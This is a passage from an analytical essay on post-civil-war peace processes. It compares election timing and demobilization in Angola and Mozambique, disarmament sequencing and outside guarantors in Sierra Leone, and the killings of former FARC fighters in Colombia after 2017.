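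Until then the process had looked fairly successful. *Portuguese mediation and the peace talks* reports that the ceasefire held very well despite clashes in two provinces that summer, and that most observers admired the election on 29 and 30 September. President José Eduardo dos Santos won just under 50% of the vote and Savimbi about 40%. Since neither had a majority, the law required a run-off.

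It never took place. Savimbi alleged widespread fraud, and UNITA pulled out of the new army on 5 October. Its demobilized fighters returned to their units. By November, according to *Angola* (1994), the country was in a civil war even more devastating than the previous one.

By then the government had demobilized about 80% of its troops, while UNITA, which had lost the election, had kept most of its forces. This left the government in the window of vulnerability. The joint army that was supposed to protect both parties hardly existed.

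### Mozambique waits

Mozambique's FRELIMO government signed a peace agreement with the RENAMO rebels on 4 October 1992, the day before UNITA left Angola's new army. The original timetable was even tighter than Angola's, with demobilization due within six months and elections within a year.

According to UNMAS's *General Peace Agreement*, a history of Mozambique's peace process by the UN's mine-clearance service, the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council in December 1992 that a successful election would be impossible until the military situation was fully under control. He cited "recent experiences elsewhere", presumably meaning Angola. The Council changed the plan, agreeing that Mozambique should not vote until the parties had fully carried out the military terms.

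Assembly and demobilization were slow to start in Mozambique. RENAMO refused to assemble its fighters until 65% of the UN troops had arrived, and the UN did not finish deploying until May 1993. The parties later agreed to move the election from October 1993 to October 1994. The first camps opened on 30 November 1993, and demobilization began in March 1994.

As in Angola, an imbalance soon appeared. By 22 April 1994 the government had demobilized 14,306 soldiers and RENAMO 561, according to Peace Accords Matrix. President Joaquim Chissano suspended the government's demobilization on 5 May, complaining that RENAMO was not keeping pace, and resumed it six days later. By then RENAMO had demobilized 1,585 soldiers, and by September 18,227. Many soldiers were impatient to leave. In June about a thousand commandos near the capital demanded immediate demobilization and two years of back pay, and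 in July government troops looted a market over unpaid wages and delays.

The table compares the two countries on the same date in their election years, when Mozambique was eight weeks from its vote and Angola was four. In the last four weeks before Angola's vote, its government nearly closed the demobilization gap with Mozambique's government, but UNITA stayed far behind RENAMO.

| | Angola | Mozambique |
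|---|---|---|
| Time from agreement to vote | 16 months | Almost 25 months |
| Government troops demobilized by 2 September | 54,737 of 115,640 (47%) | 52,108 of 67,042 (78%) |
| Rebel troops demobilized by 2 September | 7,257 of 49,800 (15%) | 18,227 of 24,649 (74%) |
| Share of the planned new army formed | 19% | About 26% |
| UN military personnel | 350 observers | About 6,000 troops and observers |
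| UN police | 126 | 1,068 |

Both countries were far behind schedule in forming their new armies. In Mozambique, the Secretary-General suggested in July that half of the planned 30,000 soldiers could train after the election, which relaxed the Council's condition. The main military difference between them on election day was therefore that most of RENAMO's fighters had demobilized and most of UNITA's had not.

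RENAMO still came close to rejecting the election. On the first day of voting its leader, Afonso Dhlakama, alleged irregularities and announced a boycott. UN officials, ambassadors and the presidents of neighbouring countries pressed him to reconsider, and he voted the next day. Chissano beat him by 53.3% to 33.7%, and RENAMO won 109 of the 250 seats in parliament. Chissano refused to form a coalition government, but RENAMO stayed in opposition and did not take up arms again until 2013, when it began a low-level insurgency, according to Maputo Accord, a website on the later peace process.

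### How much the delay explains

Mozambique differed from Angola in much more than its election date. Its UN mission had roughly one soldier or observer for every 15 troops registered by the two sides, though many of the UN soldiers were guarding roads and railways. According to *The United Nations and the Peace Process*, the mission cost an estimated $294.8 million in 1994 alone. The mission also set up a trust fund to help RENAMO become a political party, so Dhlakama had something to lose by leaving the peace process. Walter notes the political scientist Donald Rothchild's claim that payments from British business interests had already helped persuade him.

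RENAMO also had fewer ways to keep fighting than UNITA. The UK government's *Mozambique case study* explains that the region's white-minority governments had built up RENAMO to weaken Mozambique rather than take it over, and that a settlement became possible only as the Cold War and apartheid ended. UNITA had lost foreign support too, but it could sell diamonds.

Walter gives most of the credit to guarantees. The two leaders had agreed that RENAMO would provide 15,000 of the new army's 30,000 soldiers and could keep running the areas it held until the election. Walter argues that RENAMO could accept Chissano's refusal to share power because it still had troops and territory to fall back on.

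The troop figures do not support the military part of this argument. By September 1994 only 3,478 RENAMO fighters had joined the new army, which had about 10,000 soldiers just before the vote. Angola's accords, like Mozambique's, had also promised an equal split. The territorial part is more convincing, since RENAMO won the most votes in five of the ten provinces and, according to Walter, refused to give up authority there after the election.

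Walter also writes that neither side had disarmed by the election. This can be consistent with the UN's figures, because fighters can demobilize without handing in all their weapons. UN Peacekeeping reports that the mission recovered about 155,000 weapons, and the parties reportedly hid many more. But most of Dhlakama's fighters had gone home, while most of Savimbi's were still with their commanders.

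The delay probably mattered because it gave the camps time to open and soldiers time to demobilize. In October 1993, the original election date, the camps had not opened and nobody had demobilized, so a vote then would have looked a lot like Angola's. But an extra year in Angola might have achieved little with only 350 observers and no other incentive for UNITA to comply.

Angola's next peace process also suggests that election timing was not the whole explanation. The parties signed a new agreement in 1994 and the UN sent several thousand troops, but UNITA returned to war in 1998 without having lost another election.

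### The case for voting first

An early election gives a government a popular mandate. Until then, the incumbent rules because it held the capital when the fighting stopped, or an unelected coalition rules because its members were armed. Supporters also say that early elections make peace agreements easier to reach, as *Time to Kill* (Brancati and Snyder, 2013) acknowledges. Rebels who expect to do well at the polls may sign in return for a firm election date. Long delays can slow reform and let an authoritarian government recover its strength. *Timing and Sequencing of Transitional Elections* (Alihodžić, Matatu and colleagues, 2019) weighs that risk against the disorder of a rushed vote.

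Walter points out that the winner of the first post-war election will usually build the courts and other institutions that are supposed to restrain it. A party that loses may therefore never get another chance, and if it has already demobilized, it cannot enforce the promise of a second election. This gives each party good reason to keep its army until it holds seats and knows how the winner will behave.

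Nepal successfully held its 2008 election before the Maoists demobilized, while they still controlled their stored weapons. But the Maoists came first, so the election did not show whether they would have accepted defeat.

### The case for demobilizing first

An example shows why a defeated party's army matters. Suppose the party values control of the state at 100, life in opposition at 15, and its losses from a new war at 20. If its chance of winning the war is w, the expected value of fighting is 100w − 20, which is more than 15 when w is above 35%.

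| Situation after losing the election | Chance of winning a war | Value of fighting | Value of accepting defeat | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army intact | 40% | 20 | 15 | Fight |
| Army demobilized | 10% | −10 | 15 | Accept |
| Army intact, with guaranteed cabinet posts | 40% | 20 | 25 | Accept |

In this example, demobilization keeps the losing party from fighting by making war less promising. A guaranteed share of power can have the same effect, even if the party's army is intact, by making defeat less painful. The example also shows the weakness of relying on demobilization alone. If the winner can shut a demobilized party out of power completely, accepting defeat may be worth nothing to that party. It still wouldn't fight after losing, but it would foresee being shut out and refuse to demobilize before the vote.

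Soldiers can distort an election as well as reject it. Voters may back an armed party because they fear it or think it will go back to war if it loses. Demobilizing soldiers before the vote reduces both pressures and gives other parties time to organize, so voters can choose candidates other than wartime commanders.

The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Elections and Peacebuilding* (2017), which Dawn Brancati co-wrote, reprints assessments of two contrasting cases, including Bosnia's 1996 election. Before that vote, Flavio Cotti, who chaired the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), warned that voting without minimum conditions would give extreme nationalists "pseudo-democratic legitimisation". The nationalist parties that had fought the war won the election. With NATO-led troops in the country, war did not resume, but the winners continued many of their wartime policies.

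Liberia voted in 2005, after its large disarmament programme. A transitional government had replaced the wartime one, and the election had no dominant incumbent and almost no party made up of former rebels. The settlement had in effect bought off the rebel leaders instead of threatening them with trials. These conditions made the election unusually even, but the settlement rewarded people whom many Liberians wanted to see tried. Good Authority's *Where delaying elections can build peace* cites Liberia as a reason to build inclusive institutions before voting.

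Requiring demobilization before elections lets a party that expects to lose postpone the vote by keeping its soldiers. A government can do the same to stay in office. In Mozambique, the Security Council tried to prevent this by insisting in February 1994 that the vote take place no later than October. In May it renewed the UN mission for what it called a final period.

The deadline put pressure on both sides but was hard to reconcile with the Council's earlier condition. In a July report, the United Nations (1994) warned that the parties had to fix the delays in demobilization quickly for the election to take place under acceptable conditions. If they had failed, the Council would have had to drop either the deadline or the condition. Angola's sponsors had faced the same choice in September 1992 and kept the election date.

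### What the studies measured

An earlier version of *Time to Kill*, by Brancati and Snyder (2011), covers all elections after civil wars from 1945 to 2008. It uses matching, which compares early and late elections in otherwise similar countries, to test whether early voting itself raised the risk of war or whether the countries that voted early were already more fragile. Later national elections were significantly less likely to lead to a new civil war. Whether a country began with national elections, local ones or both together made no significant difference.

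Brancati and Snyder describe two ways in which an early vote can restart a war. A defeated faction may reject the result and fight at once, as UNITA did, or the winner may govern so unfairly that new grievances lead to fighting years later. They found that early elections were less dangerous after a decisive military victory, or where there was demobilization, peacekeeping, power-sharing or strong institutions. Demobilization and peacekeeping mainly address the first danger, because they make it harder for a loser to fight but do much less about a winner who governs badly.

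Matching cannot adjust for unmeasured factors, such as whether a rebel leader ever meant to accept defeat. Outside pressure also complicates the comparison. *Rushing to the Polls*, by the same two authors, explains that foreign mediators have increasingly brokered settlements and then pressed for early elections. Wars that end this way often leave two undefeated armies, which makes a return to fighting easier regardless of when the vote takes place. But the mediators may also send peacekeepers and support power-sharing, which reduces the risk.

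Thomas Flores and Irfan Nooruddin concluded in 2012 that early elections were more dangerous in countries with little democratic experience. That fits Angola, but Mozambique had never held a multiparty election either, so a lack of democratic experience cannot explain why the two countries' outcomes differed.

Aila Matanock found that peace was more durable after agreements that guaranteed former rebels a place in elections. She attributes this to the foreign observers and donors that elections bring in, who can detect violations and withhold aid. Both countries' agreements let the rebels compete, but Mozambique also had a large foreign presence and a fund that made competing worthwhile.

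Joshi, Melander and Quinn (2017), in *Sequencing the Peace*, studied the order of events rather than delay. They followed comprehensive peace agreements from 1989 to 2012 and recorded what the parties had carried out before the first election. They used survival models, which estimate how events change the risk that peace will fail over time. The election could strengthen peace if the parties had already carried out measures to accommodate each other; otherwise, peace was much more likely to fail afterwards.

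The Kofi Annan Foundation attributes this result to a transitional power-sharing government, an amnesty and the release of prisoners. Demobilization is not one of these measures. The foundation looked for measures that were swift, verifiable, costly, helpful to the process and "non-disempowering", meaning they did not strip a party of its power. Demobilization fits these criteria poorly because it takes months and removes a party's main source of power.

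The finding therefore does not support a rule that demobilization must come before elections. It also does not show that demobilization is unimportant, since Brancati and Snyder find that it reduces the danger of an early vote. The studies also cover different wars. Brancati and Snyder include wars that ended in outright victory, whereas Joshi and colleagues look only at negotiated settlements. After a settlement, both parties can usually still fight at first, so reassurance may matter more.

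Another possible explanation for the result is that a government that shares power and frees prisoners before an election already intends to keep the peace. The measures would then be partly a sign of good intentions and not only a cause of stability. They can still reassure the other side, like the costly first steps Kydd describes.

Mozambique fits this theory poorly. FRELIMO did not share the government with RENAMO before or after the election, so demobilization, foreign money and RENAMO's hold on territory probably mattered more than power sharing. Joshi and colleagues counted measures in force, not promises, and Rwanda shows why that matters. Walter describes a power-sharing agreement there that gave the government six of 22 offices and the rebels five, but the parties had not put the joint government in place when the genocide began in April 1994.

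Power-sharing can also become a problem after it has served its purpose. Brancati and Snyder warn that it keeps wartime leaders in office and can eventually lead to more fighting. Cambodia's 1993 arrangement had two rival prime ministers and ended in a coup four years later. Walter concludes that most countries will need a second transition to more open competition. An expiry date for guaranteed posts would help bring that about, but a party that expects to lose its posts will want some other protection before then.

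## Outside troops as protection during disarmament

Cabinet posts give a party a share of power, but they cannot stop an attack on its disarmed fighters. Outside troops may be able to, and every settlement with such a guarantee in Walter's 1940–1990 cases held. The parties must believe the guarantor, however, and Walter sets three conditions for that:

1. The guarantor has an interest of its own in the deal, such as colonial ties, investments or an alliance.
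2. It is willing to use force and strong enough to punish whichever side breaks the agreement.
3. It can show its resolve, for example by stationing enough troops to deter an attack without reinforcements, or by placing a smaller force where any attack would draw it into the fighting.

The earlier payoff example shows how a guarantor's strength and resolve combine. The government gained 10 from keeping its promises and 15 from attacking disarmed rebels, so a guarantor has to lower the expected gain from attacking by more than 5. If the guarantor can inflict a loss of 50, the government will keep its promises as long as it believes the chance of intervention is above 10%. If the guarantor can inflict only 10, the chance must be above 50%. If it can inflict only 4, the government will attack even when intervention is certain.

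Sierra Leone is a useful test because its main rebel group, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), in 2000 attacked the peacekeepers sent to disarm it, then disarmed in 2001 under largely the same accord.

### Sixty days to disarm

The Revolutionary United Front (RUF) had been at war with the Government of Sierra Leone since 1991. In January 1999 the rebels and their allies overran most of Freetown, the capital, before ECOMOG, a West African force made up largely of Nigerians, drove them out. Six months later the government and the RUF signed the *Peace Agreement* (1999), known as the Lomé Accord after the capital of Togo.

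The accord gave the RUF's leader, Foday Sankoh, a pardon, the status of a vice-president and the chair of a commission overseeing the country's diamonds. It also promised the RUF four cabinet posts and all fighters an amnesty. In return, ECOMOG and UN observers would disarm the RUF and the Civil Defence Forces (CDF), a pro-government militia. The army would stay in barracks with its weapons in guarded armouries.

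Disarmament had to begin within six weeks of the signing on 7 July and finish by 4 September (day 60). If it began on the last permitted day, the monitors would have 17 days to disarm the whole country.

The accord named Togo, the United Nations and three other organizations as "moral guarantors" but did not oblige any of them to fight. According to UNAMSIL's *Sierra Leone*, a history of the UN mission, the Security Council created the mission on 22 October, seven weeks after disarmament was supposed to end. The Council authorized 6,000 troops and observers, and raised the limit to 11,100 in February 2000. Only 7,391 had arrived by 1 March.

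### The RUF tests the peacekeepers

The newly arrived troops soon showed that they would often give way to the RUF. A United Nations report (2000) describes how the RUF took weapons and vehicles from a Guinean convoy in January, and Kenyan troops surrendered their weapons in two ambushes. In February, RUF fighters blocked an Indian convoy for two days until it turned back. The RUF also ran a prison that reportedly held people for trying to join the disarmament programme.

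Meanwhile, the government's side was disarming faster. Between 1 March and 15 May, 4,749 CDF members entered the programme, compared with 898 from the RUF. RUF leaders complained that outsiders cared only about disarmament and ignored the public jobs the accord had promised them. In its next report, the United Nations (2000) accepted that political and administrative delays had not helped, but it blamed the RUF most.

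The crisis began at a camp in Makeni, in the north. On the morning of 1 May, UN observers demobilized ten RUF fighters, the only ones who had come forward there. The local RUF commander demanded five of the fighters back, probably to punish them for leaving. When the UN refused, his men seized seven UN personnel and wrecked part of the camp. The last ECOMOG troops went home the next day. Under the accord, they were supposed to leave only as a restructured national army deployed, and that army was far from ready.

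Over the following days the RUF captured most of a Zambian battalion sent to help. It detained 500 UN personnel in all, according to Global Policy Forum. The UN suspected that the RUF was testing its resolve, partly because peacekeepers were about to enter the diamond fields at Koidu. Many CDF members and former soldiers who had disarmed took up weapons again to defend the capital.

Troop numbers alone would not have predicted this. In her statistical analysis, Walter counts 500 soldiers as a moderate guarantee and 10,000 as a strong one, and the UN had 9,251 in the country in mid-May. But the Secretary-General acknowledged that the UN had planned the force assuming the parties would cooperate. Some units fought bravely, and two groups broke out of encirclement on 9 May. By then, though, the RUF had learned over four months that it could take peacekeepers' weapons without much risk.

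### A different balance of force

British troops landed on 7 May, officially to evacuate British citizens and others for whom Britain was responsible. They secured the airport, which freed UN soldiers to defend the approaches to Freetown. Within days Britain had widened its aims to supporting the UN mission and Sierra Leone's army. British troops repelled an RUF attack at Lungi Lol on 14 May, according to War on the Rocks. Britain then began retraining the army so that it could eventually defeat the RUF, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

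Britain met Walter's conditions better than the UN had. It was the former colonial power, its troops were better equipped and had a naval force offshore, and it had fought when the RUF attacked. But it had clearly taken the government's side, so it could hardly reassure the RUF that someone would punish the government for cheating. The UN had to provide that reassurance. The Security Council raised the UN mission's limit to 17,500 troops in March 2001, and the mission ran the camps where both sides would disarm.

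The RUF also faced pressure from abroad. In late 2000 it joined raids into Guinea, and Guinean artillery and helicopters struck its positions in northern Sierra Leone. Its main backer, President Charles Taylor of Liberia, came under UN sanctions. The UK government's *Sierra Leone case study* concludes that only combined military, diplomatic, economic and legal pressure on Liberia effectively cut off the RUF's support.

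Continuing the war had therefore become much less attractive. The RUF signed a ceasefire in Abuja, Nigeria, in November 2000 and agreed to let the UN deploy throughout the country. At a second meeting in Abuja on 2 May 2001, the two sides agreed to restart disarmament.

### Both sides, one district at a time

A communiqué of 15 May, reproduced in The Sierra Leone Web's *Meeting of the Joint Committee on Disarmament, Demobilisation and Reintegration* (2001), set out the practical terms. The RUF and the CDF would disarm simultaneously, starting with Kambia, a district on the Guinean border, where they had from 18 to 28 May. They would declare their fighters and weapons by location, share a demobilization camp and send joint teams to watch the disarmament. Once a district's deadline had passed, searches for remaining weapons could begin.

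As the fighters in Kambia disarmed, the national army returned to the district for the first time in four years, with the task of stopping RUF raids into Guinea. That gave Guinea less reason to attack the area. The United Nations reported that the head of its mission, Oluyemi Adeniji, personally disarmed the RUF's brigade commander there.

By 31 May, 1,096 RUF and 2,406 CDF fighters had disarmed, according to the Mail & Guardian's *RUF hands over more weapons* (2001). The RUF's figure was close to the 1,000 it had estimated for Kambia. The CDF's figure was more than double the number it had declared for Kambia and neighbouring Port Loko combined, so either it had understated its strength or outsiders had joined for the benefits. The RUF also returned weapons and vehicles it had taken from peacekeepers the year before.

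In this first step, the RUF disarmed about 6% of the fighters it would eventually disarm in this phase, and the CDF about 9%. If either side had cheated, the other would still have had most of its force.

Disarmament was harder in Kono, the diamond district around Koidu. The district had no camp at first, and the process stalled. UN News' *Sierra Leone, rebels agree to resume disarmament process* (2001) reported a new deal under which both sides would dismantle their checkpoints from 18 July. According to the text published by The Sierra Leone Web (2001), all mining would stop, and fighters could carry weapons only on the way to a reception centre, supervised by their commanders. Stopping the mining meant neither side could profit by disarming last.

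The local CDF members still would not take orders from their national leader, Hinga Norman, who they said had stopped supplying them. They insisted on hearing from their own chiefs, UN News' *Sierra Leone* reported. An exchange between two organizations can fail if the people who sign it do not control the fighters in a particular district.

The joint committee declared disarmament complete on 17 January 2002. Peace Accords Matrix counts 47,076 fighters disarmed in this last phase and 72,490 since the first programme began in 1998. UNAMSIL's *Thousands of Ex-Fighters Disarmed and Reintegrated* (2005) gives totals of 75,490 fighters and 42,330 weapons.

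| | By May 2000 | May 2001 to January 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside force | 9,251 UN troops and observers; ECOMOG leaving | Up to 17,500 UN troops and observers; British support for the army |
| Timetable | Whole country in 60 days | One group of districts after another |
| Order | CDF disarmed faster than the RUF | Both disarmed together in each district |
| RUF fighters disarmed | 4,949 | 19,183 |
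| CDF fighters disarmed | 9,038 | 27,695 |

### Sequencing or coerced defeat?

The RUF's disarmament can reasonably be called a defeat. The RUF had lost much of its foreign support, the government had held Sankoh since May 2000, and Britain was training an army to beat it. Outside forces protected its fighters while they disarmed, but it gained little from disarming, and its party won no seats in the May 2002 election. In March 2003 the prosecutor of a UN-backed court announced indictments of Sankoh and Issa Sesay, who had led the RUF through disarmament, as well as Norman of the CDF (United Nations 2003). The Lomé amnesty did not protect the RUF's leaders from that court.

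But the RUF still had about 19,000 fighters in 2001 and held much of the north and east. It had not been defeated in battle, and its enemy's militia disarmed alongside it, a concession that defeated armies do not usually win. Walter counts only agreements reached by give-and-take as settlements, but admits that a very large outside force blurs the line between a negotiated peace and an imposed one.

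Coercion probably explains why the RUF agreed to disarm, and the sequence helps explain how it could disarm without a new round of fighting. The two sides were still clashing in the east in May 2001. If the RUF had disarmed alone, the CDF could have taken Kono, and RUF commanders would have had good reason to stop disarming. The two causes cannot be cleanly separated on this evidence, because the stronger force and the simultaneous steps came at the same time. New leadership may also have mattered, since Sankoh had obstructed disarmament even when the RUF had cabinet posts.

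Sierra Leone also supports Walter's caveat that a guarantee can help only enemies who already want an alternative to war. In 1999 the RUF could still hope to keep its army, its diamonds and its ministries, so protecting it while it disarmed did not address the main problem.

### Can political reconstruction replace troops?

In *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, Peceny and Stanley (2001) argue that forceful guarantees are not always needed. They compare three settlements of the 1990s. Nicaragua had the strongest security guarantees and was the least stable, while El Salvador and Guatemala were more stable with no forceful guarantee. Peceny and Stanley credit international support for liberal democracy, which they think changed the institutions and identities of the former enemies. If enemies come to see each other as political opponents, neither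 side needs foreign soldiers for protection.

Walter had already partly answered this objection in 1997 with her point about untested institutions. Such institutions may protect a party in five years, but it needs protection now. The comparison with Nicaragua is also weaker than it looks, because outsiders may offer the strongest guarantees where peace is most fragile, and three countries are too few to rule this out.

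El Salvador is still a problem for any claim that outside troops are necessary. Walter left it out of her data because its peace had not yet lasted five years, but that peace went on to last much longer. However, the FMLN did not depend on reform alone, since it also protected itself by demobilizing in stages and keeping a hidden arsenal.

That combination may not work elsewhere. In Sierra Leone, the Lomé Accord offered ministries, a legal party and a constitutional review to the RUF, which still used its remaining fighters to attack. Peceny and Stanley could fairly answer that the government never delivered some of the promised posts. Reconstruction seems most likely to replace outside troops where both sides want to compete in elections and the weaker one can protect itself until it trusts the result.

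### The guarantor's own promise

A guarantor also has a commitment problem, because promising to defend a disarmed party is easy but keeping the promise may get soldiers killed. Suppose the guarantor expects to lose 20 soldiers if its troops defend a camp and none if they withdraw. Once the attack comes, it has reason to withdraw unless it cares enough about the country, or about its own reputation, to accept the losses. Walter therefore asks for a guarantor with an interest of its own.

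She expected concern for reputation to discourage early withdrawal. She noted that President Clinton, under pressure to leave Somalia in 1993, warned that leaving would damage American credibility "with friends and allies". American troops still left within six months. In Rwanda, Belgium withdrew its peacekeepers after extremists killed ten of them in April 1994, and the Security Council cut the mission to a few hundred people as the genocide spread.

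Placing soldiers in an attacker's path makes it harder for the government that sent them to stay out of the fight, but only if a stronger force can come to their aid. In May 2000, the RUF took hostage small UN units stationed deep in its territory. When members of the Security Council called for a tougher mandate that month, the Secretary-General warned that it would raise false expectations and lead to deaths unless governments also supplied the troops and were willing to use them.

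Outside troops can do as much damage by leaving too early as by refusing to fight. In January 2000 Nigeria, which had carried most of the burden in Sierra Leone, agreed to delay its withdrawal by 90 days to avoid a security gap, but the delay ran out before the UN force was ready. The Security Council was more careful after disarmament, planning a phased reduction whose pace would depend on security and on whether Sierra Leone's own forces could take over (United Nations, 2003). The last peacekeepers stayed until the end of 2005. The Lomé Accord had also tied ECOMOG's departure to the new army, so such a condition helps only if someone keeps supplying and paying for troops when the army is late.

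## The safety of former fighters after disarmament

UN soldiers stayed in Sierra Leone for almost four years after its fighters disarmed, whereas the observers in Colombia were unarmed. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist guerrilla army, handed over its rifles in June 2017 after more than 50 years of war. The government did not then attack, but by 26 September 2026 the UN had verified the killing of 501 former FARC fighters, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Jefe de la ONU pide dar continuidad a la implementación del Acuerdo* (2026). Former fighters remained vulnerable long after the handover, and most of the danger seems to have come from groups that never signed the peace agreement.

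### How the FARC disarmed

The Colombian government and the FARC signed the final agreement on 24 November 2016, after voters had narrowly rejected an earlier version, and the disarmament timetable started on 1 December. The FARC's fighters were to gather in 26 assembly zones, mostly in remote areas where they already operated. Neither soldiers nor armed guerrillas could enter a one-kilometre-wide strip around each zone. Joint teams from the government, the FARC and the UN monitored the ceasefire, while the UN alone received the weapons and kept them in containers.

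| Share of the fighters' own weapons | Planned deadline | Handed over by |
|---|---|---|
| First 30% | 1 March 2017 | 7 June |
| Next 30% | 31 March | 13 June |
| Last 40% | 30 April | 26 June |

The delay began because the government had not finished building the camps, and many fighters arrived in January and February to find no housing or running water. At the end of May the parties agreed on a new deadline, and the FARC then handed over its weapons in under three weeks instead of the planned two months. This left the FARC little time between instalments to see what it was getting in return.

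It mattered less because the government had already delivered some of its main concessions. Congress passed an amnesty law in December 2016. In May 2017, two weeks before the first instalment, it amended the constitution to guarantee the FARC's future party ten seats in Congress for two terms.

By September the UN had collected 8,994 weapons, including those from hidden caches. That was more than one for each of the roughly 7,000 fighters in the zones, a much higher ratio than in Aceh or Nepal. This makes large secret stocks less likely. The usual figure of 14,000 former fighters includes part-time militia members and released prisoners.

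### What the FARC remembered

The FARC first tried politics after a 1984 ceasefire with the government, when it helped found a legal party, the Patriotic Union. The party won seats in Congress in 1986. Paramilitaries, drug traffickers and members of the security forces then killed its members for years, including two of its presidential candidates, Jaime Pardo Leal in 1987 and Bernardo Jaramillo in 1990. The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), the tribunal that the 2016 agreement created to try the war's worst crimes, counts 5,733 members and supporters killed or disappeared.

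The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Colombia responsible in a judgment published in January 2023. It found that state agents had taken part in some of the attacks and that the authorities had tolerated others and failed to investigate them.

The killings gave the FARC good reason to be wary of disarming, although keeping its army throughout them had not saved the party's politicians. The army may even have made things worse for them, since their enemies treated every party member as a guerrilla in civilian clothes. But it also gave survivors somewhere to go. Iván Márquez, who had represented the party in Congress, returned to the FARC and later became its chief negotiator in the talks that led to the 2016 agreement. Members of a party that had given up its camps and rifles would not have that refuge.

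The negotiators added protection that would last after the fighters handed over their weapons. The agreement with the FARC set up a special unit of prosecutors for attacks on former fighters, a commission to plan how to dismantle the groups likely to carry out such attacks, and a security system for people in politics. Some former guerrillas became state-paid bodyguards for their own leaders, so the FARC had a small legal armed force after giving up its guerrilla army.

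### Who has been killed, and where

The danger to former fighters grew after the FARC disarmed. The UN verified 31 killings in 2017, 65 in 2018 and 77 in 2019. The number has since fallen, to 13 in the first nine months of 2026. But Radio Santa Fe also reports that the UN recorded 15 attempted killings in 2026, up from five in 2025, so deaths may have fallen partly because more attacks failed.

The JEP's count is higher than the UN's. El País' *Firmantes del Acuerdo de Paz han sufrido homicidios y otras violencias* (2026) reported that JEP investigators had recorded 533 killings between 1 December 2016 and 30 October 2026, along with 31 forced disappearances, 34 kidnappings and 1,584 victims of forced displacement. The extra month explains only a few of the 32 additional deaths. The rest of the difference is probably because the UN counts only cases it has verified itself.

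An estimated 14,000 fighters laid down their weapons, according to ABC News' *Colombia's new government* (2026), so on the UN's figures about 3.6% have since been killed, or roughly 365 a year per 100,000 former fighters. The government told the UN Security Council that 132,930 people were murdered in Colombia between July 2016 and August 2026, or about 25 a year per 100,000 inhabitants. Former fighters have therefore faced about 14 times the national risk. Their past does not explain all of the difference, since most of them are men and many live in the most violent parts of the country.

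The United Nations (2026) had counted 493 victims by June, of whom 12 were women, 64 were Indigenous and 59 were Afro-Colombian. Colombia's Ombudsperson, who heads the state's human rights office, sees particular risk in eight departments, including Cauca, Antioquia, Norte de Santander and Nariño. *JEP alerta por violencia contra firmantes de paz* (Morón, 2026) reports her office's finding that 67% of the killings took place in municipalities where it already had an early warning in force. This suggests that the state lacked a response more often than it lacked information, but because such warnings cover many places, it does not prove that anyone could have predicted a particular attack.

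Identifying the killers is much harder. The United Nations attributes most of the insecurity to armed groups fighting over territory and illegal business where the state is weak. Some of these groups press former fighters to join them or extort money from their farms and workshops. In *12 signatories of Colombia’s peace process killed so far in 2026* (Dorado Suaza, 2026), Francisco Daza of the Colombian foundation PARES estimates that the perpetrator is unknown in 70–80% of killings of former fighters, community leaders and human rights defenders. By June the special prosecutors had obtained 109 convictions, only five of them against people who had ordered attacks. The UN has verified 742 killings, attempted killings and disappearances, or about seven for each conviction.

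### Betrayal and failure to protect

Disarmed fighters face two dangers that require largely different remedies. The state can betray the agreement by attacking its former enemies or withdrawing what it promised them, or it can honor the agreement but fail to stop someone else from killing them.

In Walter's theory, the danger is that the government will betray fighters who have disarmed, and the remedy is to deter it from doing so. Foreign troops, aid that donors can cut off, and seats in parliament all do this to some extent. They have little effect on a gang of 30 men who control a cocaine route, signed no agreement and receive no aid. To stop such a gang, the state needs police who stay in the area, prosecutors who find out who ordered an attack, and somewhere safe to move people in the meantime. A guarantor that only restrains the government could even do harm if it discouraged the army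 from pursuing the gang.

Most of the evidence from Colombia suggests that the state has failed to protect former fighters, not that it has targeted them. The United Nations verified the killing of one former fighter in the three months from 27 March 2026, and received reports of 33 killings of community leaders between 27 March and 1 June. Most community leaders never belonged to the FARC, yet the state protects them just as badly. It is therefore more likely to be weak or indifferent in the regions where these killings happen than to be taking revenge on old enemies.

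In exceptional cases, state agents kill former fighters themselves. In April 2019 a Colombian army corporal killed Dimar Torres, a former FARC member, in Norte de Santander, and was later convicted. Neglect can also become betrayal if officials know about a danger for years and choose not to act. The Inter-American Court took this view in the Patriotic Union case, holding Colombia responsible for attacks its officials had only tolerated.

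Colombian courts have focused on the state's failure to protect former fighters. In January 2022 the Constitutional Court declared an "unconstitutional state of affairs" because the state had so widely neglected the agreement's security guarantees. This finding lets the court order reforms across many agencies at once, and it issued further orders in 2025. The JEP has its own protection order and called 59 mayors' and governors' offices to a hearing on it in November 2026. Morón reports that the JEP told them former fighters need housing, work and a state presence that lets them stay where they live, in addition to bodyguards and armoured cars.

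The figures support the JEP's position. Nearly 85% of former fighters live outside the official reintegration areas that grew out of the assembly zones. Giving two bodyguards to each of the 11,000 people still in the reintegration process would take 22,000 guards. Making a district safe also protects residents who never fought, but it requires many local authorities to act. By June 2026, only seven departments and 11 of more than 1,100 municipalities had adopted the government's protection plan for former fighters.

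Court orders can force officials to hold meetings and write plans, and they give former fighters a way to complain, but they cannot create a police force. Killings of former fighters have declined since 2019, though the evidence doesn't show how much the courts contributed. Killings may also have declined because the people most at risk had already died or moved away.

### A new government inherits the promises

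Former fighters still risk betrayal. Abelardo de la Espriella, who became president in August 2026, has threatened to dismantle the JEP, Dorado Suaza reports. The tribunal offers lighter punishment to former fighters who testify about their crimes. They cannot take back a confession, just as they cannot take back a destroyed rifle. If another court could use the confession to impose an ordinary prison sentence, a commander who had confessed would be worse off than one who had kept quiet.

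So far the government has told the UN that it intends to respect the constitution and the legal obligations arising from the agreement. It has broken more clearly with its predecessor's talks with other armed groups. On 18 June 2026, according to the United Nations, 99 members of one such group, the CNEB, assembled and disarmed in Putumayo as part of those talks. The previous government was then in its last weeks and could not bind the next one. In August the new president announced that he would end all the talks.

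Former FARC members have also lost their guaranteed seats in Congress. The ten reserved seats covered only two terms, and the FARC's party, now called Comunes, lost its representation after the March 2026 election, according to Colombia One's *UN Calls for Violence-Free, Non-Stigmatizing Campaign in Colombia*. The seats expired while former members were still being killed, and a few months before a less friendly government took office.

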